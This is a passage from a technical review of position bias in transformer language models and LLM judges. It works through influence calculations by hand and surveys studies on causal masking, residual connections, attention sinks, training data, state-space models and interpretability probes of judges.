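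The models' confidence also fell before it recovered. Extra points can only rule out possible curves, so the dip cannot come from the problem becoming more ambiguous. Showing the most informative points first made the dip come earlier, and showing the least informative first delayed it. These results show that the models are sensitive to order, but not whether the first or the last points had more influence.

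Lei and Cooper also found that a model's predictions changed when it answered several questions in one reply instead of separately. In one reply, each predicted value could depend on the values already written. The predictions then formed a more coherent curve but matched the observed points less closely. Similarly, when a judge scores several texts in one reply, its early scores might influence the later ones, even if it could read all the texts before giving any score.

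### When order carries information

A fixed set of points on a curve means the same in any order, and so do two candidate answers to one question. Any order effect is an error when the order of presentation carries no information about whether the hypothesis is true, because Bayes' rule then gives the same final probability for every order, even if the items overlap in content.

In many real tasks, later material deserves more weight. A second blood test can supersede the first, and a user's latest message can withdraw an earlier instruction. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people's tendency to give the most recent outcome the most weight, and treats it as a limit on rationality. But if the outcomes come from a system that may have improved or broken down, the latest one is the best guide to what it will do next.

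Training on ordinary text could teach a model to favour later material for this reason, and the habit would become a bias when the order is arbitrary. To distinguish this bias from correct use of time, researchers could write a date on every item and shuffle the items. A model that uses time correctly should give extra weight to the item with the latest date wherever it appears, while a model with a recency effect will favour whatever comes last in the prompt.

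## Why would the architecture favour early and late text?

The structure of a transformer makes some positions more influential than others, though training can also teach a model to give later material more weight. The causal mask favours early text, while the residual connection and the common positional encodings favour late text. These effects can be worked out by hand for a model with four tokens.

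### Four tokens by hand

Suppose a text has four tokens, and each token draws equally on itself and every earlier token. Token 1 draws only on itself, token 2 gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the first two tokens, token 3 gives 1/3 to each of the first three, and token 4 gives 1/4 to all four. The model predicts the next token from the vector at position 4, so the influence profile is each token's share of that vector. After one layer, each token's share is 0.25, so no position has an advantage.

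In the second layer, token 4 again averages four vectors, but these are now mixtures. The vector at position 1 still contains only token 1. The vector at position 2 is half token 1, the vector at position 3 is one-third token 1, and the vector at position 4 is one-quarter token 1. Token 4 appears in only one of the four vectors, its own. The contributions are therefore

token 1: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.521

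token 2: (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.271

token 3: (1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.146

token 4: (1/4) / 4 = 0.063

Token 1 now has more than eight times the influence of token 4, although no token gave it extra weight. Early tokens gain influence because they affect the final position both directly and through the tokens after them.

Now add a residual connection, so that each new vector is half the old vector and half the attention average. (Real layers add the two, but only their proportions affect the shape of the profile.) A quarter of the final vector has then skipped attention in both layers, half has passed through attention once, and a quarter has passed through it twice:

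token 1: 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.25 + 1/4 × 0.521 = 0.255

token 2: 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.25 + 1/4 × 0.271 = 0.193

token 3: 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.25 + 1/4 × 0.146 = 0.161

token 4: 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.25 + 1/4 × 0.063 = 0.391

This is a U-shape. The last token gains because the residual connection carries it straight to the output, and the first token keeps part of its advantage from the mask. Whether the U survives in a deeper network depends on how much attention contributes at each layer:

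| Layers | Attention's share of each new vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | all | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 0.793 | 0.136 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0.201 | 0.143 | 0.120 | 0.536 |

### Collapse onto the first token

Primacy can grow with depth even when attention is unequal. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that in an attention-only network with a causal mask, the first token's share of every vector approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, while the shares of all other tokens shrink exponentially. The proof assumes that the network's weight matrices stay within fixed bounds, which ensures that softmax gives every permitted token at least some minimum weight. Each layer therefore passes a little more influence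 to the first token, which keeps that influence because it can attend only to itself.

If the attention mask lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, influence still collapses onto the first token, but more slowly, because information has to travel in several steps. If the mask lets the first few tokens all attend to one another, influence collapses onto that group. Both results match earlier observations of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

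Positional encodings work against the collapse. ALiBi, a simple alternative to RoPE, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Within one layer, attention then falls exponentially with distance. But the number of indirect routes rises with distance, and over t layers a token x places back has an influence roughly proportional to

(number of ways to choose x items from t + x) × e^(−mx)

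where m is the strength of the penalty. This peaks at about x = t / (e^m − 1). With m = 0.1, the most influential token is about 19 places back after 2 layers and about 304 places back after 32. RoPE behaves similarly if the model relies on its slowly rotating components, although its penalty on distance is much weaker.

The paper also reports experiments in which small networks learned to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. In the training lists, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. In the test lists, it appeared twice with different labels, only one of which was correct. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate the networks were when the correct label was first in the list than when it was last.

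| Positional encoding | Attention only, 2 layers | Attention only, 6 layers | With residual, 2 layers | With residual, 6 layers | With residual, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 10.6 | 26.6 | 13.8 | 1.5 |
| Distance penalty | −7.3 | 1.4 | −16.4 | 8.7 | −0.5 |
| RoPE | −0.2 | 4.4 | 39.4 | 43.6 | 2.4 |

Without residual connections, the deeper networks favoured early items more, as the theory predicts. With residual connections, the bias had no consistent relation to depth, and in several cases the networks favoured the start more strongly than those with attention alone. This is consistent with the four-token example, where the residual connection increased the last token's influence, because the last token in these lists was the query, and any extra influence it gained would not have helped the items near it.

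### How much each layer mixes

Deep language models do not ignore everything after the first token, so the collapse theorem cannot describe them. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the residual connection to the theory. Here λ is attention's share of the new vector, which was 1/2 in the worked example, and it can differ between layers.

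Three features of the architecture provably push influence in fixed directions. With a causal mask, adding a layer can move influence only towards the start of the text. A stronger residual connection (a lower λ) can move it only towards the end. A positional encoding that favours recent tokens can also move it only towards the end, though the proof covers encodings such as ALiBi that add a fixed term to each attention score, and not RoPE.

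The proofs assume that a later token gives no more of its attention to the text before any given point than an earlier token does. Equal attention meets this condition, since token 2 gives half its attention to token 1 and token 3 gives a third. Individual heads can break it, for instance by attending to one particular earlier word, so the researchers checked averages over many texts. The condition failed in at most one in a million comparisons for models with ALiBi and in 0.42% for models with RoPE, and the failures were tiny.

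These results do not guarantee a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that meets the condition, yet the middle token has 84% of the influence, while the first has 2% and the last has 14%. In that example, tokens 2 and 3 both draw almost entirely on token 2.

In a network with unlimited layers, influence collapses onto the first token if the λ values add up to infinity, but later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite. Any constant λ, however small, adds up to infinity, so a residual connection alone does not prevent collapse. Values that halve at each layer (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1 and do prevent it. The sum also helps to explain the profiles of real models, which have a finite number of layers. In the four-token table, eight layers at λ = 1/10 (a sum of 0.8) give a profile much like that of two layers at λ = 1/2 (a sum of 1).

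Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their theory on ten open models of 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, for 30 settings in all. They estimated λ for each layer from the sizes of the vectors that the residual connection and attention contribute, then predicted the influence profile over 256 tokens. They compared this prediction with a measured profile, based on how much a tiny change to each token's input would change the probability of the predicted next token. They expressed the difference between the two profiles as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

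| Prediction | Average distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 |
| λ fixed at 1/2 | 0.60 |
| λ measured for each layer | 0.09 |

The improvement is large, but the attention-only prediction is a weak baseline. It puts most of the influence near the first token, so its distance is roughly the average position of the measured influence, which is a little past the middle of the text. A prediction of equal influence everywhere would therefore have had a distance between about 0.12 and 0.26. The theory's 0.09 is still better, but by a smaller margin than the one in the table.

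Other checks support the theory. When the researchers measured influence by blanking out each token instead, the average distance was 0.10, and the two ways of measuring influence differed by 0.06. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the measured λ still gave the best prediction for every model, although a fixed λ of 1/2 did almost as well for some smaller ALiBi models (for BLOOM-7B1, 0.15 with the fixed λ and 0.14 with the measured one).

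In the strongest check, the researchers multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models, and predicted beforehand whether the first and last 26 positions would gain or lose influence. All 24 predictions had the right direction, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were usually smaller than predicted. In BLOOM-7B1, weakening attention lowered the first 26 positions' share of influence by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a predicted 1.21. The theory treats attention patterns as fixed, but altering one layer also changes the attention in later ones.

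### Before any training

The measured λ values come from trained models, so a good fit cannot show that the architecture alone produces the U-shape. Chowdhury (2026) makes this objection in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* and studies untrained models. In these models, queries and keys are random, so on average no earlier token matches better than another. Each token therefore attends about equally to every token available to it, as in the four-token example.

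For a long text, let x be a token's position as a fraction of the length. After H layers of equal attention without a residual connection, the influence at x, relative to the average, is

(ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

For one layer, this equals 1 everywhere. For two layers, it is 4.6 at a point 1% of the way through the text, 0.69 halfway through, and 0 at the end. A residual connection adds a spike at the last token and a further term for each number of layers in which information can pass through attention. The spike has size (1 − λ)^H if λ is the same in every layer.

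Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, using random weights and texts of 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE left the profile almost unchanged, again with a correlation of 0.99. Rotating a random vector gives another random vector, so RoPE cannot make near tokens match better than distant ones until training gives the queries and keys some structure. Untrained versions of GPT-2, which uses a different positional encoding, also had a U-shaped profile.

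This is good evidence that neither training nor positional encoding is necessary for a U-shaped profile. Chowdhury's description of the middle as a "factorial dead zone" is less convincing. For 24 layers, 1/(H − 1)! is about 1 in 2.6 × 10^22, but the highest and lowest influence in the untrained model differed by a factor of only about 100. The factorial describes routes that pass through attention in all 24 layers, and routes that skip attention in some layers contribute far more to the middle.

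The spike at the end can also look more important than it is, because the charts use a logarithmic scale. With 24 layers and λ = 1/2, the last of 2,048 tokens would have about 85 times the influence of the token before it, but less than one ten-millionth of the total influence. A smaller λ would give the last token a much larger share.

Chowdhury then measured the same architecture after full training, on 200 sequences from a question-answering dataset. The U-shape remained, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. The rise in influence near the end now covered the last 10% to 15% of the tokens. When the text consisted of excerpts from different documents, sharp peaks also appeared at the boundaries between excerpts. In a separate run of 100 training steps, the influence of the middle weakened relative to that of the last token.

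Chowdhury concludes that training does not overcome the architectural valley, and the measurements support that for this model and this kind of training. They do not show that the trained model simply inherited the valley, because training must have made it ten times as deep. The wide region of influence near the end also appeared only after training. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that equal attention with a constant λ gives a declining curve with a spike at the last token, whereas they found a broad U in trained models.

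### Is the bias unavoidable?

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) calls the bias towards early positions an inevitable consequence of causal masking. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) extend this claim to behaviour in *Bias by Necessity*. They present proofs that primacy, anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate) and dependence on order are unavoidable in models that generate text one token at a time. They also conclude that position bias in LLM judges is a fundamental property of the architecture, which would mean that no amount of training could remove it.

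Wu and colleagues start from the total attention each position receives, which they call its privilege. In one layer of the four-token example, token 1 receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 and token 4 receives 0.25. They claim that privilege falls from each position to the next in any model with a causal mask and some attention between tokens. But one step of their proof works only if later tokens give equal attention to the two positions being compared. In a three-token counterexample, token 2 gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to token 1, while token 3 gives 0.9 to token 2 and 0.05 to each of the others. Token 1 then receives 1.15 in total, less than the 1.8 that token 2 receives.

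The theorem about primacy has two further problems. First, it defines primacy bias as any difference between the model's outputs for a sequence and its reverse. That is order sensitivity, and even a judge that always chose the last answer would have "primacy bias" under this definition. Second, the proof assumes that the model's output depends on position, which means some reordering must change the output, so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

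A causal mask alone does not guarantee that the output depends on position. In the one-layer version of the four-token example, the first three tokens can change places without changing the final vector. Models with many layers and positional encoding are very likely to be sensitive to order on some inputs, but the theorem sets no minimum size for the effect, so it would hold even if order shifted a judge's probabilities by only one part in a billion.

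The anchoring theorem has a similar weakness, because later layers can cancel or fail to use information that an internal vector contains. Wu and colleagues reason that the model's answer must reflect the irrelevant number because attention carries some information about that number into the vector from which the model answers. They estimate that at least 3.2 nats (about 4.6 bits) of this information reach the answer of a typical model. To get this figure, they multiply 32 layers by an average attention of 0.05 and by 2 nats of information per layer, and they describe the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

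The last theorem concerns the computation needed to remove the bias by averaging over every order. A list of n items has n! orders, so exact averaging soon becomes impractical. Ten items have more than 3.6 million orders. Averaging over a random sample of k orders instead leaves an error of at most about 1/(2√k). This limits averaging for long lists, but not other methods. Two answers have only two orders, so a judge comparing them needs just one extra run with the answers swapped.

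Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Each model made 200 numerical estimates after reading eight sentences, one of which contained an irrelevant number. The number had more effect when it came earlier. An exponential curve fitted the decline better than a straight line or a power law, and accounted for 89% of the variation. The six models with published figures had anchoring rates of 38% to 51%.

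In these tests, early numbers had more influence than late ones, a direction of effect that the proofs lack. The study included no model without a causal mask, so it does not show that the mask was responsible. In a companion experiment, a number placed before the background information also anchored 289 people more strongly than one placed after it. People have no causal mask, so the same pattern can have another cause. None of the tests had a model choose between two texts.

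### From influence to preference

For a judge, the peaks of a U-shaped profile need not fall on the answers. The first tokens of the prompt usually belong to the instructions, and the last ones to closing instructions or a marker that opens the model's turn. Suppose the instructions and question take up the first 30% of a long prompt, the first answer the next 30%, the second answer the next 30%, and closing text the last 10%. With equal attention, two layers and λ = 1/2, the influence is:

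| Part of the prompt | Share of influence |
|---|---|
| Instructions and question | 32% |
| First answer | 21% |
| Second answer | 17% |
| Closing text, except the last token | 5% |
| Last token | 25% |

The influence profile rises sharply at the end, but the second answer still has less influence than the first. The second answer would benefit from this rise only if the rise were wide enough to reach it, which is possible in trained models such as Chowdhury's Qwen2.

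Even if we knew these shares, we could not tell from them which answer the judge prefers. Herasimchyk and colleagues and Chowdhury both measure how much the output changes when a token changes, but not whether the change is for or against an answer. Having more influence can help or hurt the first answer, depending on whether the judge rates it as good or bad.

A small extension of the simple model of the verdict makes this concrete. Let q₁ and q₂ be the judge's assessments of the first and second answers, positive for a good answer and negative for a poor one, and let w₁ and w₂ be the influence of each answer. Then

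first answer's lead = w₁q₁ − w₂q₂

which is the same as

first answer's lead = (w₁ + w₂)/2 × (q₁ − q₂) + (w₁ − w₂) × (q₁ + q₂)/2

The first part depends on the difference in quality, like d in the simple model. The second part, b, is the pull of the first slot and depends on the average quality of the two answers. If w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.4, two equally good answers with q = 2 give the first a lead of 0.4. With the same influence profile, two equally poor answers with q = −2 give the first a lead of −0.4, so the second wins.

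Yin and colleagues found this reversal in GPT-4o-mini and two other models. It could arise because the first option has more influence, but only if the models compare each option with an implicit standard, as they conjecture, so that a poor option counts as negative. Nobody has measured how much influence each option has in those tests.

The architecture alone cannot explain the pattern. GPT-4o-mini had the same layers, mask and weights when it judged good options and poor ones, and only the content changed. Architecture is a more plausible cause of differences between models, because models with a causal mask and residual connections can still differ in depth, positional encoding and λ. But a difference in influence would not explain why one judge favours the first slot and another the second unless we also knew how each judge turns influence into a verdict.

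Researchers could test the connection in an open model by measuring how much each answer raises or lowers the score of one verdict token relative to the other, then comparing pairs of good answers with pairs of poor ones. If differences in influence, multiplied by average quality, predicted the position preference, the architectural theory would help to explain judgement as well as influence. If the preference reversed without following that product, something else the model had learned would have to determine its direction.

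## What does training add to the architecture?

The main alternative to the architectural explanation is that models favour certain positions because training rewarded them for doing so. For example, a model trained on text in which the useful material usually came late might keep favouring late material even when order is irrelevant.

Training on ordinary text could reward attention to either the start or the end of the input. Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, suggest that predicting the next word teaches models to rely on the most recent tokens. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, point out that news articles put key information first. An explanation based on training therefore predicts primacy or recency only if it specifies what the training rewarded.

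The causal mask does not determine whether a model favours early or late items. Hutter and colleagues hid a relevant document among similar ones and found that Llama 2 and Solar did worse when it came last, while Mixtral did worse when it came first. All three models have a causal mask.

### Memory tasks that produce each effect

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang tested the training account in *Lost in the Middle* without using natural text. They trained three architectures (GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B) from random weights on lists of 64 random nouns.

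| Training task | What the model had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | all 64 nouns, in any order | near-perfect recall, usually starting from the beginning of the list |
| Running span | the last n nouns, with n between 1 and 7 | better recall of the latest nouns |
| Both together | the last n nouns, then all 64 | U-shaped recall in the GPT-2 models; near-perfect recall in Llama, starting from either end |

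The recency effect follows from the training task, in which the model needs only the last n nouns, with n from 1 to 7. If every value of n is equally likely, the model needs the last noun in every trial and the seventh from the end in one trial out of seven. It never needs the first 57.

Primacy is harder to explain, because every noun matters equally in free recall. The models recalled nearly the whole list, so the effect was a tendency to start with the first noun. The researchers had shuffled the nouns in the target answers, so on average training did not favour starting there. But if a model always outputs its most likely next word, even a slight bias towards the first noun would make it start with that noun almost every time.

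Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on free recall to find the source of that bias. A recurrent network, which reads the list one word at a time into a running memory, recalled the first nouns almost perfectly and usually began with the first one. T5 is an encoder-decoder model whose encoder lets each input token draw on the tokens before and after it. It recalled nouns from all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start with any of them.

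These results partly support both accounts, since neither the architecture nor the task alone determines the pattern. The same GPT-2 architecture produced primacy, recency or both, depending on the task, and the same task produced primacy in models that read from left to right but not in T5.

Salvatore and colleagues attribute the difference to the autoregressive design of GPT-2 and the recurrent network. But T5 also writes its answer one token at a time, so the difference more likely comes from how the models read the list. The recurrent network and T5 also store the list differently, and the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

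A second task gave similar results. The models saw a list of symbols, then a short run from it, and had to fill in the symbols that came next. They did almost perfectly when the run could come from anywhere in the list or when it came mostly from near the end. Training on both versions together produced a U-shape, which was again much weaker in Llama. Position may therefore matter most when a model lacks the capacity to meet every demand, although none of these tasks required it to prefer one item to another.

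### Moving the evidence in the training data

Yu and colleagues directly changed the training data for dense retrievers. These models turn a query and each document into vectors, then rank the documents by how closely their vectors match the query's. The researchers fine-tuned eight pretrained models on sets of about 41,000 Wikipedia examples. The sets had the same mix of document lengths but differed in whether the evidence appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the document, or equally often in all three positions.

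All eight models came to favour the position where the evidence had appeared during training. The table shows how far retrieval quality fell from the best position to the worst, as a percentage of the best, for four of the models on one test.

| Model | Causal mask | Trained on early evidence | Trained on middle evidence | Trained on late evidence | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | no | 28% | 37% | 53% | 14% |
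| ModernBERT-large | no | 35% | 17% | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-2-medium | yes | 59% | 23% | 43% | 8% |
| TinyLlama, no positional encoding | yes | 56% | 27% | 39% | 13% |

BERT has no causal mask, yet it learned to favour the beginning or the end depending on its training data. The models with a mask favoured late material before fine-tuning, and training on examples with early evidence reversed that. Balanced training reduced sensitivity to position in all the models but did not eliminate it.

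This is strong evidence that training can set the direction of a position effect, but it doesn't show that ordinary training does so in judges. Yu and colleagues tied relevance to position far more closely than natural data would, and a retriever encodes each document separately instead of comparing two in one prompt. The closest equivalent for a judge would be training it on pairs in which the better answer was usually in the same slot.

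### Attention sinks

Attention sinks, the heavily attended tokens from the previous section, also develop during training. The sink is usually the first token, often a special marker that opens the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 78% of heads in the 405B version.

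A common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head must still attend to something when no token is relevant. Attending to a token with a very small value vector adds little to the head's output. If 80% of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the output is only about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a sink is unavoidable in one such task, where the model must combine earlier tokens when a trigger appears and output zero otherwise. ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, solves the same task without a sink.

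Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. Repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens more and more alike, and idle heads slow this down. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread further through the network if they had removed the opening marker. Small models they trained on 128-token texts formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed many more.

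*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains how the first token attracts so much attention. That token's key vector is small but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it acts as a constant bias. This account of how a sink works is compatible with both of the other explanations, which concern why one forms.

Training also affects what the sink depends on. When Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always in first place, removing the marker after training eliminated the sink and made the model's predictions much worse. Without a fixed marker in training, the sink formed on whatever token came first.

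It is less clear whether attention sinks cause primacy. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention layers that had strong sinks in their trained models. Free recall fell most at the first noun but also declined across the list. The GPT-2 models lost their U-shape on the combined task, while running span hardly changed. Disrupting attention at other positions harmed recall only locally, which suggests that the first token has a special role.

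But disrupting a whole attention layer also removes everything else the layer does. It lowers λ, attention's share of each new vector, which in Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory moves influence away from the start. Performance on the early nouns might have dropped for that reason even if sinks played no part.

By the same reasoning, an attention sink could weaken primacy. A head that attends mostly to a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little to the residual stream, which lowers λ and should shift influence towards later tokens. Heavy attention to the first token is therefore poor evidence that early content has more influence.

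None of these studies tested whether sinks affect which answer a judge prefers. In a typical judging prompt, the sink token is the opening marker, which comes before both answers. Because of the causal mask, its vector is identical in the orders AB and BA, so it carries no information about which answer came first. It could still affect the verdict by changing how much the heads draw on the answers.

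### From early layers to late ones

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, estimated how much the vector at each position contributed to predicting the next word, at each layer of four trained models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window through a text one word at a time, so every word they analysed appeared once in each of the ten positions.

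In the early layers, the last two positions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% if all positions had counted equally. This share rose with depth until the final word's position accounted for almost all of the total. The first two positions had their largest share in the early layers, where it exceeded 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but in Phi-2 their share stayed low throughout.

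This result is compatible with the proof that extra layers move influence towards the start of a text, because the two concern different quantities. The influence profile traces the output back to the original tokens, whereas Rahimi and colleagues measured where the information was at each layer. If attention has copied something from the first word into the last word's vector, their method attributes it to the last position from that layer on. The model computes its prediction from the last word's vector, so the final layer must show complete recency whatever the earlier words contributed.

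Function words, such as "the" and "of", had a stronger recency effect than content words in most layers, while content words had a stronger primacy effect. Rahimi and colleagues suggest that function words mainly help with local grammar, while content words carry meaning that remains useful over longer distances.

This difference probably comes from training, since nothing about random weights should make a model treat the two classes differently. The source of the profiles' overall shape is less clear. The shape hardly changed across eight texts and a scrambled one, with correlations above 0.99, so it comes from the model rather than the text. But all four models were already trained, so these results cannot show whether it comes from architecture or training. The models also only predicted the next word, so the results do not show how they would weigh two answers.

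### A model without attention

Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and therefore no attention heads that could form sinks. It reads tokens one at a time and updates a running state. For each channel, one of the parallel parts of this state,

new state = A × old state + B × new input

where A controls how much the channel retains. If A is 0.9 at every step, a channel keeps only 0.5% of an input after 50 steps. If A is 0.999, it keeps 95%.

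In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave two trained Mamba models lists of 8 to 128 facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked them to complete one of the facts. Recall was U-shaped, with facts near the start and end of the list recalled better than those in the middle. The dip in the middle was deeper when every fact used the same verb, so recall depended on the list's content as well as on position.

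Recency follows from the update rule because the latest facts have had the least time to fade. Placing random tokens between the list and the question lowered recall, especially for the latest facts.

To explain primacy, the researchers looked for channels that retained most of their early input until the end. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they set A to zero in these channels while the model read the first fact. This erased what the channels held at that point, and recall of the first fact fell sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels had little effect. The smaller model gave similar results, but the researchers had to intervene in more layers to get a strong effect.

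The intervention shows that these channels help to store the first fact, but it doesn't fully explain why the model recalls the first fact better than the tenth, since a channel that forgets slowly should retain both. Part of the reason may be that the state normally starts at zero, so the first fact enters an empty memory. In another test, Airlangga and colleagues filled the state of one layer with random values instead, and recall of the middle facts improved and the U-shape flattened.

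Attention is therefore not necessary for either effect, although transformers may produce them in a different way. Training on human text may not be necessary for primacy either. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports primacy in models related to Mamba that were trained only on a synthetic memory task, so the effect could not have come from human text.

### Near the context limit

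The pattern also depends on how much of a model's context window (the maximum length of input it accepts) is filled. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They put a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text, and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of each model's window.

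The U-shape was clearest when the input filled no more than half of the window. Beyond that, the first position's advantage shrank and sometimes became a disadvantage, while the last position kept its advantage. When Llama-3-70B had to reason about a passage in a full window, it did best when the passage was at the end, worse when it was in the middle, and worst when it was at the beginning. This may explain why the middle often did better than the start on long inputs in *HELMET*.

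Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shape is stronger on short inputs because models train mostly on short texts. The causal mask alone does not explain this difference; Chowdhury's formula, for instance, does not include the size of the context window. Training and positional-encoding settings are more likely causes, but Veseli and colleagues did not vary either one.

They also asked the models about a fact, stated in the text, that each reasoning question required. When a model answered this simpler question correctly, its reasoning accuracy depended much less on position, and for some models hardly at all. Much of the position effect in reasoning therefore seems to come from models failing to find the fact. A judge comparing two 200-word answers is in a different situation because the whole prompt would fill only about 1% of a 128,000-token window.

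### Base models and tuned models

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. Tuning changes the model's weights but not its architecture, so if a judge preferred one position only after tuning, the architecture could not fully explain that preference. Few studies have compared models' position preferences before and after tuning.

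Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models*, compared base and tuned versions of four models. The models had to match requests such as "I need a new PIN" to one of up to 150 numbered labels. The researchers conclude from charts of accuracy at each position that the tuned versions consistently had a stronger primacy effect, but their accuracy figures for the 150-label set are less consistent.

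| Model | Base: usual order | Base: correct label first | Tuned: usual order | Tuned: correct label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 26% | 12% | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B | 8% | 46% | 2% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 36% | 37% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 41% | 77% | 39% | 68% |

Putting the correct label first helped the tuned version more than the base version for Llama 2 7B (39 points versus 23) and Llama 3 8B (26 versus 16). For the other two models, it helped the base version more. Some accuracies are also close to zero, which makes the comparisons unreliable.

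Another problem is that the first option was always "Label 1". *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* points out that results from this format may reflect a preference for small numbers, which are more common in text. The claim that tuning strengthens primacy therefore has weak support.

Findings on related effects are also mixed. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that tuning mostly increased other cognitive biases. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), the Llama 2 chat models were generally less affected than the base models by changes designed to bias survey answers, especially changes of wording. Ok and Lee's base and tuned models lost almost the same amount of accuracy when the passage came last.

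Late training could pass on position bias through reward models, which score answers during preference training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found this bias in strong reward models and warns that models trained with them could learn it. Training for reasoning seems a less likely source. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 favoured the last answer in human-preference pairs, but DeepSeek-V3, which does not specialise in reasoning, behaved similarly.

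A better design would test the same model after every stage of training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) did this to study a bias towards harmless options in OLMo 3, whose developers released the intermediate versions. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the bias appeared during direct preference optimisation. The Think model went through the same stages without acquiring it, possibly because its preference data compared reasoning instead of chat responses. A swap test on the same versions would show when a position preference appears.

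The most direct evidence about a judge comes from *Writing-Zero* (2025), in which a model fine-tuned to compare pieces of writing initially tended to score the second response higher. During reinforcement learning, the rate at which it preferred the first response moved towards 50%, even without a special correction for position. The architecture had not changed, so this judge's preference for one position must have depended on its training. A rate of 50% would not rule out order sensitivity, because a bias towards the first response in some pairs can cancel a bias towards the second in others.

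## What happens inside a judge when order changes its verdict?

Training changed a judge's preference for one position in *Writing-Zero*, so researchers with the model's weights can look for the parts responsible. In open-weight judges, switching off a small set of attention heads removes roughly a third to a half of the position bias. Nobody has explained what those heads do, and outsiders can't run the same test on closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude.

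### Three grades of evidence

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, September 2026) distinguishes three claims about a judge's internals. The weakest is decodability, which means that a probe can read some property from the activations. Causal influence means that changing the activations changes the verdict. Causal use means that the judge relied on that information to reach its verdict when nobody had changed the activations.

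Later layers ignore much of what activations contain, so a successful probe doesn't show that the information it decodes influences the verdict. An intervention that changes the verdict doesn't show that the judge normally uses that information either, because the intervention can push the network into a state that ordinary prompts never produce. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim that the information can be decoded from their judges and can influence verdicts, but they leave open whether the judges normally use it.

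To illustrate the methods, suppose an open-weight judge picks whichever answer in the Japan pair comes first, as GPT-4 did. In the simple model of the verdict, that happens if answer A is better by d = 0.5 and the bias toward the first slot is b = 1.

A probe needs many pairs, some that flip and some that don't. For each pair, the researcher records h, the residual-stream vector just before the verdict, and fits

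probability of a flip = σ(w·h + c)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and c is a constant. If the probe then gives higher probabilities to new pairs that flip than to new pairs that don't, h contains information related to flipping.

In activation patching, the researcher saves h at some layer of the BA run, then runs AB and overwrites h at the same layer with the saved vector. If the verdict changes, the difference between the two vectors was enough to change it.

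This test can miss position bias. In an ordinary swap, the texts trade places while the labels stay with the slots, so a judge that always picks the first slot answers "A" in both runs. Copying the last layer's vector from one run into the other then doesn't change the answer. The patch is most informative when the judge prefers the same text in both orders, because its answer then changes from "A" to "B".

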